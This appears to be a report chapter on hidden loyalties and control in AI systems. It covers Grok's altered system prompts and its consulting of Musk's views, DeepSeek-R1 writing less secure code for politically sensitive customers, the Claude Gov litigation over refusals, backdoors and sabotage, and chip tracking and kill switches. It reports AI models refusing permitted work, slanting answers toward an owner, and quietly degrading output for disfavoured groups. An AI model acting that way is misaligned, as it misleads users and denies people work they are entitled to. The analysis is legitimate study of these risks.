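Grok answers questions in its own app and through an account on the social network X. In February 2025, users noticed that its system prompt told it to ignore sources that accuse Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. According to techyes' *Grok blocked results saying Musk and Trump ‘spread misinformation’*, xAI's head of engineering, Igor Babuschkin, blamed a former OpenAI employee who had joined xAI and made the change without approval. *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, by the programmer Simon Willison, reproduces a since-deleted post in which Babuschkin wrote that the employee had thought the change would help. Babuschkin added that xAI deliberately left the prompt unprotected so that users could see it, which is probably how they found the instruction.

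xAI removed the instruction, but Grok's answers did not fully change back. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that answers to the same questions remained softer. In tests that April, Grok still did not repeat its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspects that xAI also used other methods, such as fine-tuning. Routine model updates or different search results could have had the same effect.

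Early on 14 May, someone changed the prompt of the Grok account on X. Grok then began writing about an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including ones about a baseball player and a picture of a dog. Aric Toler, a reporter at the *New York Times*, documented the replies that day, and two other news outlets confirmed them. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI said the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and violated company policy. Whoever made the change got around xAI's existing review process for prompt changes, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI did not name the person.

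The company restored the earlier prompt and promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It also promised stricter checks on prompt changes and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

Some of Grok's replies included the claim that its instructions required it to treat the genocide as real. This is weak evidence, because a language model can produce a false description of its own instructions. X appears to have deleted many of the replies, which makes it harder for outsiders to reconstruct what happened. On 15 May, Grok cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggested that this may have been a side effect of an instruction to distrust mainstream accounts, which would mean that an instruction meant for one topic affected another.

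### Two more incidents in July

In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X and called itself "MechaHitler". This time xAI blamed its own software instead of an employee. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports xAI's explanation that an update on the night of 7 July had restored discarded instructions. The update was live for 16 hours. xAI then removed the old code and published the new prompt.

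Willison noticed that one of the instructions xAI blamed, the instruction that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", did not appear anywhere in the history of the prompts that xAI had been publishing since May. He considers xAI's manual publishing inadequate and recommends publishing every new prompt automatically when it goes into use.

xAI released its next model, Grok 4, in the same week. The data scientist Jeremy Howard found that when he asked it about Israel and the Palestinians, 54 of the 64 citations in its answer concerned Musk's views, as MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) reports. Users could see this because the app displays a log of the model's reasoning and searches. The Decoder reports similar searches for questions about abortion, immigration and the First Amendment, but not for a question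 about the best type of mango.

Willison (*Grok*, 2025) saw the same behaviour on his first attempt. He asked Grok for a one-word answer on whether it supported Israel or Palestine. The model searched X for Musk's posts about the conflict, wrote that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence", and answered "Israel". When another user asked the same question, the model searched for Grok's own past statements instead and answered "Palestine".

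Willison then asked Grok for its system prompt. The prompt contained no instruction to consult Musk, but it included one to search for sources representing all sides of controversial questions. Willison guessed that the model had inferred from "You are Grok 4 built by xAI" that its owner's opinion was relevant. When he changed the question from whom "you" support to whom "one" should support, the model ran ordinary searches and wrote a long comparison of both sides.

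xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July. It said the model reasons that an AI has no opinions, and then looks for what xAI or Musk has said so that it can align itself with the company. Fortune (2025) quotes the statement, in which xAI says that it has adjusted the prompts. A new line told Grok to base its answers on its own analysis, "not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". This line did not change the weights, so the tendency could return wherever the line is missing.

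### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive customers

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (November 2025) tested whether irrelevant details about a customer affect the code a model writes. CrowdStrike sells security products, so it stands to gain when companies worry about such risks.

The researchers ran the full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion weights, on its own, without any filters in DeepSeek's app or online service. They wrote 50 coding tasks and combined each with 121 versions of a system prompt. The basic version described the model only as a helpful assistant that generates code. Others added a type of customer (such as a financial institution), a politically sensitive detail (such as "based in Taiwan" or "run by Uyghurs"), or both. None of these details was relevant to the task. The model attempted every combination five times, producing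 30,250 programs, and a second language model rated how vulnerable each one was.

Without the added details, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's programs were vulnerable, compared with 16% for a Western open model, according to Lawfare. When the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2%. The increase is 8.2 percentage points, or about 43% of the baseline, which CrowdStrike rounds up to "almost 50%". VentureBeat reported "up to 50% more insecure code", which could be misread to mean that half of the programs were insecure.

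The design implies 250 programs per prompt version, so a rate of 27.2% means 68 vulnerable programs, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. Among 120 altered prompts, a gap this large could easily appear once or twice by chance. CrowdStrike also reports statistically significant effects for several sensitive terms, including Falun Gong (a religious movement banned in China), Uyghurs and Tibet, and chance is much less likely to explain that pattern. However, the only exact rate it gives for an altered prompt is for the Tibetan control system.

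The rating method could also have introduced error. A person checked 85 of the ratings and found the judging model 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code. Its mistakes would not create a gap between results with and without the political details if they were equally common in both, but they could if the model rated politically labelled code more harshly. CrowdStrike does not say whether it tested for such a bias.

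In a follow-up test, CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek-R1 to build a website for a Uyghur community. The site worked and had password storage and an administrator's panel, but it never checked whether a visitor had logged in, so anyone could open the panel. CrowdStrike repeated the request, and every site had severe flaws. Sites for a football fan club also had flaws, but much milder ones.

When asked to write code for Falun Gong, DeepSeek-R1 refused in 45% of cases, whereas Western models almost always complied. In some of these cases, its written reasoning contained a detailed plan for the task, but the final answer was a one-sentence refusal. CrowdStrike calls this an "intrinsic kill switch". The name is misleading because the refusal comes from the model's weights, and CrowdStrike's report gives no evidence that anyone can operate it remotely.

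These findings rest on CrowdStrike's own tests. Coverage in Lawfare and VentureBeat relies on its figures, as does OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents. The entry dates from September, before CrowdStrike published its full method, and mentions nearly twice as many flaws in code for certain groups, a larger effect than in the November report. The closest thing to a second test is CrowdStrike's own run on a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, which often showed a stronger bias. This suggests that the bias can pass between models, but it is not an independent check. Other researchers could run one because DeepSeek-R1's weights are public, although CrowdStrike's report does not include the 50 tasks.

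### Instruction, training or inference

A model may favour someone because it is following a deliberate instruction, because training produced the tendency as a side effect, or because it is inferring what its owner would want.

xAI's own statements establish that there was an instruction in both the February and May incidents, but not who wanted it. The Decoder sees a pattern of steering towards Musk's politics and points out that he had repeatedly promoted the claim about South Africa. This shows that the May change matched his views, but not that he ordered it. xAI presumably has the log of prompt changes and the messages around each one, which would probably settle the question. Outsiders have only the company's word that the two employees acted alone.

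Grok 4 seems most likely to have inferred that it should consult Musk's views because his company built it. The published prompt contained no instruction to consult him, and the behaviour changed when Willison stopped asking for the model's own opinion. However, someone could also have trained the model to agree with Musk when asked for its opinion, which might look the same. Telling Grok 4 that a different company had built it could help distinguish the two explanations. If it then looked up that company's owner, this would support inference. If it still searched for Musk, training would be more likely. xAI could also look for examples in its training data that reward agreement with Musk. It mentioned neither check in its July statement.

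*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* cites a deployed model that systematically searched for one person's views before answering some political questions. The model is almost certainly Grok 4. The case is a useful precedent because it shows that a commercial model can favour a powerful person without any instruction in its prompt. But it is weak evidence of a secret loyalty, since any user of the app could open the log of these searches.

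DeepSeek-R1 is the hardest case. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to identify the cause, but thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model specifically to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". CrowdStrike suggests that training to meet this requirement taught the model to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad, and that this association affected the code it wrote. This would be a form of emergent misalignment, in which training in one narrow area makes a model behave badly in others. VentureBeat accused DeepSeek of "weaponizing" Chinese regulatory compliance, which the study does not show.

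The flaws also suggest an accident. One program for a Tibetan financial institution contained passwords or keys in plain text and was not valid code. A saboteur would want the customer to install the program, so code that fails to run would be of little use. The increase from 19% to 27% is also small compared with the effects of backdoors planted in earlier experiments, although a careful saboteur might prefer a small effect because it is easier to deny.

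Researchers could narrow this down without DeepSeek's help by running the same test on the base model that DeepSeek started from, whose weights are also public. If the gap is missing there, a later stage of training created it. They could also test groups that people widely dislike but that have no special importance to Beijing. CrowdStrike's list already includes one, the Islamic State, and worse code for that group would be weak evidence of loyalty to China. An investigator would need DeepSeek's training data and internal instructions to establish intent. Chinese law requires developers to explain their training data and algorithms to the authorities, so the Chinese government may be able to get answers that foreign customers cannot.

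### What a published prompt leaves out

In February, one employee changed the answers of a widely used chatbot by editing its system prompt. The May change was conspicuous because it affected answers to unrelated questions, such as those about dogs and baseball. If the instruction had affected only questions about South Africa, users might well have mistaken the answers for ordinary bias.

Most large developers do not publish their system prompts. *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, compared eight companies in November 2025 and found that only Anthropic and xAI published theirs. Anthropic has published the prompts for its Claude apps since August 2024, but these do not apply to products that customers build on the model, and Willison found that they omit the descriptions of the model's tools.

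It is unclear how current xAI's collection of prompts is. Willison (2026) wrote in April, in *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, that Anthropic was the only major developer publishing its chat products' prompts. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still grades companies on whether they publish prompts along with earlier versions and the reasons for them, but xAI did not return the survey for that edition.

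Willison's collection also includes a published instruction from 2026 on a matter in which the developer has an interest: the US export controls that led Anthropic to suspend two of its models in June. The instruction, in the prompt for Claude Opus 5, tells the model to confirm the suspension, give a fair account without personal opinions, and refer users to Anthropic's own statement for more. Referring users to that statement arguably favours Anthropic, but anyone can read the instruction and judge it. In February, Grok users could read Grok's instruction only by getting the chatbot to reveal it.

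A published prompt may not be the complete prompt in use, as xAI's missing text from July showed. Willison also describes a hidden prompt in GPT-5 that OpenAI adds even when a customer supplies its own. A test confirmed that it contains at least the current date. Even a complete prompt is only part of what determines a model's behaviour. According to Maginative, Musk wrote after the July posts that he had spent hours trying to fix Grok through the system prompt, but that the problem lay in the underlying model. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that training data remains opaque across the industry, and that xAI, OpenAI and Google do not disclose even basic information about their models.

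Regulators may get somewhat more, because companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to including the system prompt in their reports to the EU's AI Office. Chan (2026), in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, argues that companies should include the prompt for every product they build on a model, because the prompts can differ. Grok 4's chat prompt, for example, includes an instruction to give non-partisan answers to loaded political questions, but the prompt for outside developers does not. Chan also suggests comparing the submitted prompts with those that outsiders have extracted, to catch any that are not in use. But a report filed when a model is released could easily miss a change like the one in May 2025, which xAI reversed within about two days.

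## Claude Gov: the dispute over whether Anthropic could alter a deployed model

xAI could change Grok's answers overnight because it ran the service. In 2026, two US courts had to consider whether Anthropic had a similar power over Claude Gov, the models it builds for national security agencies. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, partly on the grounds that the company could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. The government later dropped this claim. It still won one of the two cases, largely because Anthropic trains the models and supplies their replacements.

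### What Anthropic could see and do

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024 and Claude Gov since March 2025, through platforms owned by Anthropic's partners. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the arrangement in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She relied heavily on sworn declarations from Anthropic, which the government did not contradict.

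The commercial version of Claude has three safeguards against harmful use. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, software monitors for activity the company considers harmful and can sometimes intervene, and customers agree to a usage policy. In Claude Gov, the monitoring software only records a risk score for each prompt. It cannot block a request or affect the model's behaviour, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

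The usage policy for military customers was also looser. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons fire without human involvement. Lin found that these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model or enforce the policy by technical means. If an officer had used Claude Gov for mass surveillance, Anthropic might never have known. If it had found out, it could have complained or gone to court, but it could not have stopped the model.

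The Pentagon raised no security concerns about these limits for about two years. During that time it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, after 18 months of vetting, and signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

### Two refusals and two designations

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a wider deployment on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop all its restrictions and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself, and that existing law was not written for the kind of surveillance AI makes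 possible. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X and barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic.

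The formal justification came afterwards, in a four-page risk memorandum that Michael wrote on 2 March. Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That day, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Lawfare explains that Anthropic filed two lawsuits because Hegseth had invoked two different laws. One law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, applies to the Pentagon's purchases for national security systems, and Lin heard that case in San Francisco. The other, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, and that case went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. In its brief to that court, Anthropic (2026) said it did not receive the full determination under the second law until 19 March, ten days after it had sued.

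On 26 March, Lin temporarily blocked the designation before her, along with the orders of 27 February, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the D.C. Circuit judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial management of how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

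### The memorandum and the sworn answers

Michael's memorandum was the only analysis behind the designation that Lin reviewed. He wrote that Anthropic could disable its technology or "alter the behavior of the model" during combat if it felt the military had crossed one of its red lines. He warned that Claude could "drift", or get worse, as Anthropic introduced new data. He also called the model a black box, controlled by a hostile party, that "could contain hidden biases or backdoors". He did not describe any technical means for Anthropic to interfere.

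Anthropic responded with declarations from its chief science officer and from Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector. According to them, Anthropic's only role in deployment is to hand the model over to the Pentagon or a main defence contractor. After that, the company cannot access, change or shut down the model, or read the prompts. A deployed model also cannot drift, because its weights stay the same until someone replaces them. Anthropic cannot patch Claude the way a software company patches a program, they said, and has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test before the Pentagon approves it.

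The government offered no evidence against this account, and its argument soon changed. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later, he wrote only about the risk from updates. The government's lawyers eventually told Lin that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". They argued that the department was worried Anthropic might secretly poison a new version before delivering it.

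Michael had also accused Anthropic of demanding a role in approving military operations. He later said he was referring to a meeting on 4 December 2025, where Anthropic's leaders reportedly said the Pentagon would have to call them for permission to make an exception to a red line. In an emergency, such a rule could have forced an officer to wait for an answer or break the contract. But no software enforced it, so Claude Gov would have kept running whether or not anyone called.

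A judge calls a fact undisputed when the other side offers no evidence against it. No independent party inspected Claude Gov for the court, and the technical account came from Anthropic, whose business was at stake. There are still good reasons to believe that account, because the Pentagon was best placed to notice a connection from Anthropic to Pentagon systems and had a strong incentive to report one. The Pentagon told the court that it was auditing Anthropic's technology for malicious changes, but it did not claim to have found any. Whoever holds the installed model could also check whether its hash matches that of the version the Pentagon approved.

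### Judge Lin's ruling on sabotage

Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. She found that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks any such access" to a deployed model. She also noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier in itself than any other black-box AI model. The only difference was that the Pentagon said it did not trust Anthropic.

Under § 3252, a supply chain risk is the risk that an adversary may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. Lin read this as a law against covert acts, and Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She found no specific reason to expect the company to commit sabotage. She also thought the government had not behaved as if it feared sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to treat Claude as essential to national security, Michael had continued to negotiate after signing his memorandum, and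 officials later discussed working with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos.

She concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, in violation of the First Amendment, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had failed to explain, as the law requires, why less drastic measures would not work. Anthropic lost on one claim, that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. The ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

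Lin's reasoning about future models is more convincing legally than technically. The Pentagon tests each new model with prompts that resemble its intended uses, and she observed that the government had produced no evidence that these tests would miss a planted flaw. But such evidence exists, because tests built from ordinary military tasks could easily miss a backdoor like those in *Sleeper Agents* or a loyalty like the one Lamerton and Roger trained into a model.

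The government came closest to this argument at a hearing before the ruling, where its lawyers called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them like hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). But better evidence on this point might not have changed the result. Lin noted that many suppliers could try to hide unwanted functions in an update, so the difficulty of finding them was no reason to single out Anthropic. The Pentagon also decides when to install a new model, which gave it time to hear Anthropic's side first.

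### The D.C. Circuit's ruling on manipulation

At oral argument on 19 May, two of the three D.C. Circuit judges seemed more worried about the model than about remote access to it. "It might not work in ways the government wants it to work," said Judge Gregory Katsas, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". On 25 September, Katsas and Rao upheld the designation under § 4713, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting.

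This law covers the risk that a person may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that "manipulate" covers only malicious acts, like those listed before it. The majority disagreed. As Kaitlyn Huamani of the Associated Press reports in *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), Katsas wrote that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." The majority had no reason to doubt that the company's intentions were noble.

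According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, but the majority found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The majority also cited Claude's past refusals of government requests, which Anthropic had since resolved, and the company's doubts about the government's "AI-first" strategy.

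Katsas emphasised Anthropic's own statement that it "encodes restrictions into Claude" to stop the model from doing certain tasks. He concluded that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the Pentagon considered necessary and permitted by the contract. He also described the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

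Once the government had dropped its claim about remote access, this fear made sense only if the model itself stopped carrying out requests. Something similar happened in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that anyone at the agency suspected malice. Still, a refusal can delay a user's work even if nobody intends it to.

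Henderson argued that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. This matches her remarks in May, when she said that she saw no evidence of maliciousness and called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says she argued that Anthropic did meet the definition of a supply chain risk. The summary probably omits the word "not" by mistake, since a judge who believed Anthropic met the definition would have had much less reason to dissent.

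The table compares the two rulings.

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Source of the risk | An adversary | A person |
| What the government had to show | Grounds to expect covert sabotage | Grounds to expect manipulation, whatever the motive |
| Access to the running model | None | Not needed for the ruling |
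| Reason for the designation | Retaliation for public criticism | Failed contract negotiations |
| Outcome | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld |

The rulings are compatible on the technology, because neither depends on Anthropic having access to a running model. Much of the remaining difference comes from the wording of the two laws. Huamani reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions and distinguished its case because § 4713 does not require a bad motive. But the two courts disagreed on retaliation after looking at largely the same events. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that the majority found "no causal connection" between Anthropic's public statements and the designation.

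Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the Pentagon can continue to remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. The rest of the federal government may still buy it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the case was still open in mid-November, according to the Clearinghouse. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says that such petitions rarely succeed, but that the dissent and the conflict with Lin's ruling improve this one's chances.

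### The case for each side

The government's best argument holds even if everyone at Anthropic acts in good faith. A military that relies on a model has to know that it will work under pressure. Anthropic decides in training what Claude will refuse, and it has publicly ruled out two uses that the Pentagon wants to keep open. The people who train the next version may build that view into it. The Pentagon cannot read the weights to see whether they have done so, and its tests cannot cover every situation that might arise in a war. If Claude refused an order in the middle of an operation, it would matter little to the soldiers involved whether someone at Anthropic had caused the refusal at that moment or it came from training months earlier.

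On this view, the Pentagon should not have to wait for a failure before it acts. Joel Thayer filed a brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he argues that Lin gave too little weight in her ruling to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses.

Anthropic can reply that it had reserved no such control in the software. It had written two limits into a contract, the Pentagon had worked under them for about two years, and the Pentagon could have ended the relationship at any time with Anthropic's help. A company that planned to sabotage its customer would probably not start by announcing its objections. Under the four explanations for suspicious behaviour, Anthropic's restrictions were a disclosed control, but the designation treated the company as a possible source of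 hidden controls.

Anthropic's other strong argument is that everything the government says about opaque weights also applies to rival developers. If the ability to shape a model in training makes a company a supply chain risk, so is every company that sells the Pentagon a model. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer also asks whether the D.C. Circuit's reasoning would cover a logistics contractor that refuses to send staff into a war zone without protection, or a cloud provider that threatens to cut off a customer for not paying.

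The government could answer that it was concerned about motive as well as means. Every developer can shape its model, but only Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms. That refusal is a reasonable basis for choosing a different supplier. It is weaker support for the designation, which also restricts what other companies may use in their work for the Pentagon. An open disagreement about two uses of a model is not much evidence that a company would secretly tamper with the model in other uses.

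### Training and updates as forms of control

The evidence on remote access favours Anthropic so clearly that the government stopped contesting the point. But a company with no access to a running model can still have determined much of its behaviour through training, which sets the weights. The effects of training remain wherever the model runs, even on a classified network with no connection to the developer.

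Control through training is cruder than a remote switch because the developer has to choose the model's behavior before delivery, without knowing which operation it will be used in, and cannot change it afterwards. If Anthropic trained Claude to refuse a whole category of military work, the Pentagon's tests would probably reveal it, since they imitate the work the Pentagon intends to do. A refusal limited to one rare situation would be much harder to find. A developer could plant one on purpose, which would be a backdoor, though there is no evidence that Anthropic did. Narrow refusals can also be a side effect of ordinary safety training, in which case even the developer may not know about them. Accidental refusals are probably a more realistic worry for a model's users than deliberate ones.

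An update gives the developer another chance to shape the model, but only if the customer accepts it. According to Anthropic's declarations, neither side could replace Claude Gov alone, because Anthropic had to train the new model and the Pentagon had to test and approve it. The Pentagon could protect itself from changes motivated by the dispute by keeping the version it already had. Any version it approved before the negotiations began in autumn 2025 could hardly have been altered in response to them. However, keeping an old model becomes a greater disadvantage as newer ones improve. Anthropic's strongest leverage may therefore have been its ability to withhold new models, which any supplier of a fast-improving product has.

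The contract the Pentagon wanted would have changed none of this. Its "all lawful uses" clause would have removed a legal limit on the customer but left the model's weights as they were. The government's lawyers came close to admitting this when they told Lin that the department feared secret changes to the model regardless of its contractual rights. To reduce that risk, the Pentagon would need terms that cover training, such as a list of the refusals the developer has trained into the model, access to training records, and permission for its own auditors to examine the weights. It would need the same terms from suppliers that accept "all lawful uses", because they also train their own models.

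## Control built into chips or required by law

The Pentagon feared that an American company could switch off its AI, and China had a similar fear about a chip. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, over possible backdoors in its H20. Nvidia had made the H20 for Chinese customers and limited its performance to comply with US export controls.

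### The H20 dispute

The regulator based its suspicion partly on calls by US lawmakers for location tracking in exported chips. It also said that American AI experts, whom it did not name, had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It asked Nvidia for an explanation and supporting documents.

Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. On 5 August, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that Nvidia's chips do not and should not have kill switches, because these would help hackers and damage trust in American technology. A few days later, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster claimed that a hardware backdoor could shut the H20 down remotely. The account described what such a backdoor could do but presented no test that found one in an H20.

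Neither side published evidence that could settle the matter. China did not show any suspicious circuit, firmware or network traffic, although its engineers had plenty of H20s to examine and its government had a reason to publicise anything they found. This supports Nvidia's position only moderately, because a dormant function among tens of billions of transistors would be very hard to find. Nvidia gave assurances but no independent audit. It also signs the firmware that its chips run, so it could add a kill switch to a chip that has none today through an update, if the customer installs it.

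### Locating a chip by timing its replies

A chip can have tracking without remote shutdown, and vice versa. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a popular tracking method that uses a trusted "landmark" server at a known place. The server sends the chip a message, the chip answers with a cryptographic proof of its identity, and the server measures how long the answer takes.

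No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. A server's message has to reach the chip and come back, so a reply after *t* milliseconds means that the chip is at most 150 × *t* kilometres away. Suppose a chip is meant to be in Kuala Lumpur, and a server in Singapore, about 300 kilometres away, gets its reply in 6 milliseconds. The chip must be within 900 kilometres of Singapore. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds.

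A smuggler can delay a reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but can't make it arrive early. A reply that takes 20 milliseconds could therefore come from a chip in Shenzhen or from one in Kuala Lumpur on a congested network. Using several servers in different places can narrow down the area. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, so 20 miles adds about a third of a millisecond to the round-trip time.

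The method fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key, because a computer in Malaysia could then respond in place of a chip in China. A smuggler can also disconnect the chip from the internet, in which case the verifier learns only that the chip has stopped responding.

A chip that fails a location check keeps running. Disabling it remotely would require a further mechanism, such as a stop command or a licence that expires unless renewed. Location checks and remote disabling both need a protected key and firmware that the owner cannot easily replace, so a government that has put these into every exported chip has already built part of a kill switch.

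### The Chip Security Act

The bill that alarmed the Chinese regulator was the *Chip Security Act*, which US Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. It would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification in advanced chips before export. Exporters would have had to report credible information that a chip had moved, changed hands or been tampered with.

The original bill left room for a kill switch but did not require one. It ordered a study, due within a year, of further mechanisms, including "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. The Commerce Department could then have made any suitable mechanism compulsory within two years. The study also had to consider whether each method would introduce new vulnerabilities, which is the main technical objection to such mechanisms.

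Congress has since softened the bill. An August 2025 draft, published by the House Rules Committee (2025), extended the deadline for location verification to a year. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* relays a press release from supporters stating that this version requires location verification. But ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the revised version does not require location tracking or remote shutdown and accepts some existing business practices as security mechanisms.

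By November 2026 the Senate had put the act into its version of the annual defence bill. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* cites unnamed sources who said that on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to include it in the final package. The article describes a requirement for "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism", so exporters may be able to comply without tracking each chip. The act was not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for the last half century.

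Supporters point to the scale of smuggling. A *Financial Times* investigation cited by Transformer found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips were smuggled into China within three months. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that shell companies in countries such as Malaysia typically import the chips legally, relabel them, send them on to China and disappear. The Commerce Department has too few staff to follow such shipments. Under the original bill, reliable tracking could also allow exporters to make larger shipments to more countries with less paperwork.

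Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted. That claim was hard to defend even then, and prosecutors have since charged several groups with smuggling. The industry also argued that tracking might not work. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) quotes the Semiconductor Industry Association calling the mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The former congressman who wrote the article expects tracked chips to push customers towards Chinese suppliers. He compares this to the export restrictions on American satellites that he voted for in 1998, which led foreign manufacturers to build satellites without American parts.

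Later evidence weakens the claim about feasibility. According to Newsroom America, *MIT Technology Review* reported in November 2026 that Nvidia had privately told Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, that tracking was technically feasible. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that neoclouds (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States must use its free Fleet Intelligence tool (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The tool estimates a chip's location partly from network delays and already covers more than 100,000 chips. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start.

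Fleet Intelligence is also an example of tracking without a kill switch. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), it uses an open-source program that the customer installs on its servers. The program can read data from the chips but not change anything, which the customer can check in the code. But a smuggler can choose not to install it. The tool also can't show who is using a chip, so it wouldn't reveal that a Chinese company was renting one that stays in Malaysia. The Commerce Department addressed this separately with rules on remote access that took effect on 19 November.

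### Chips that answer to several governments

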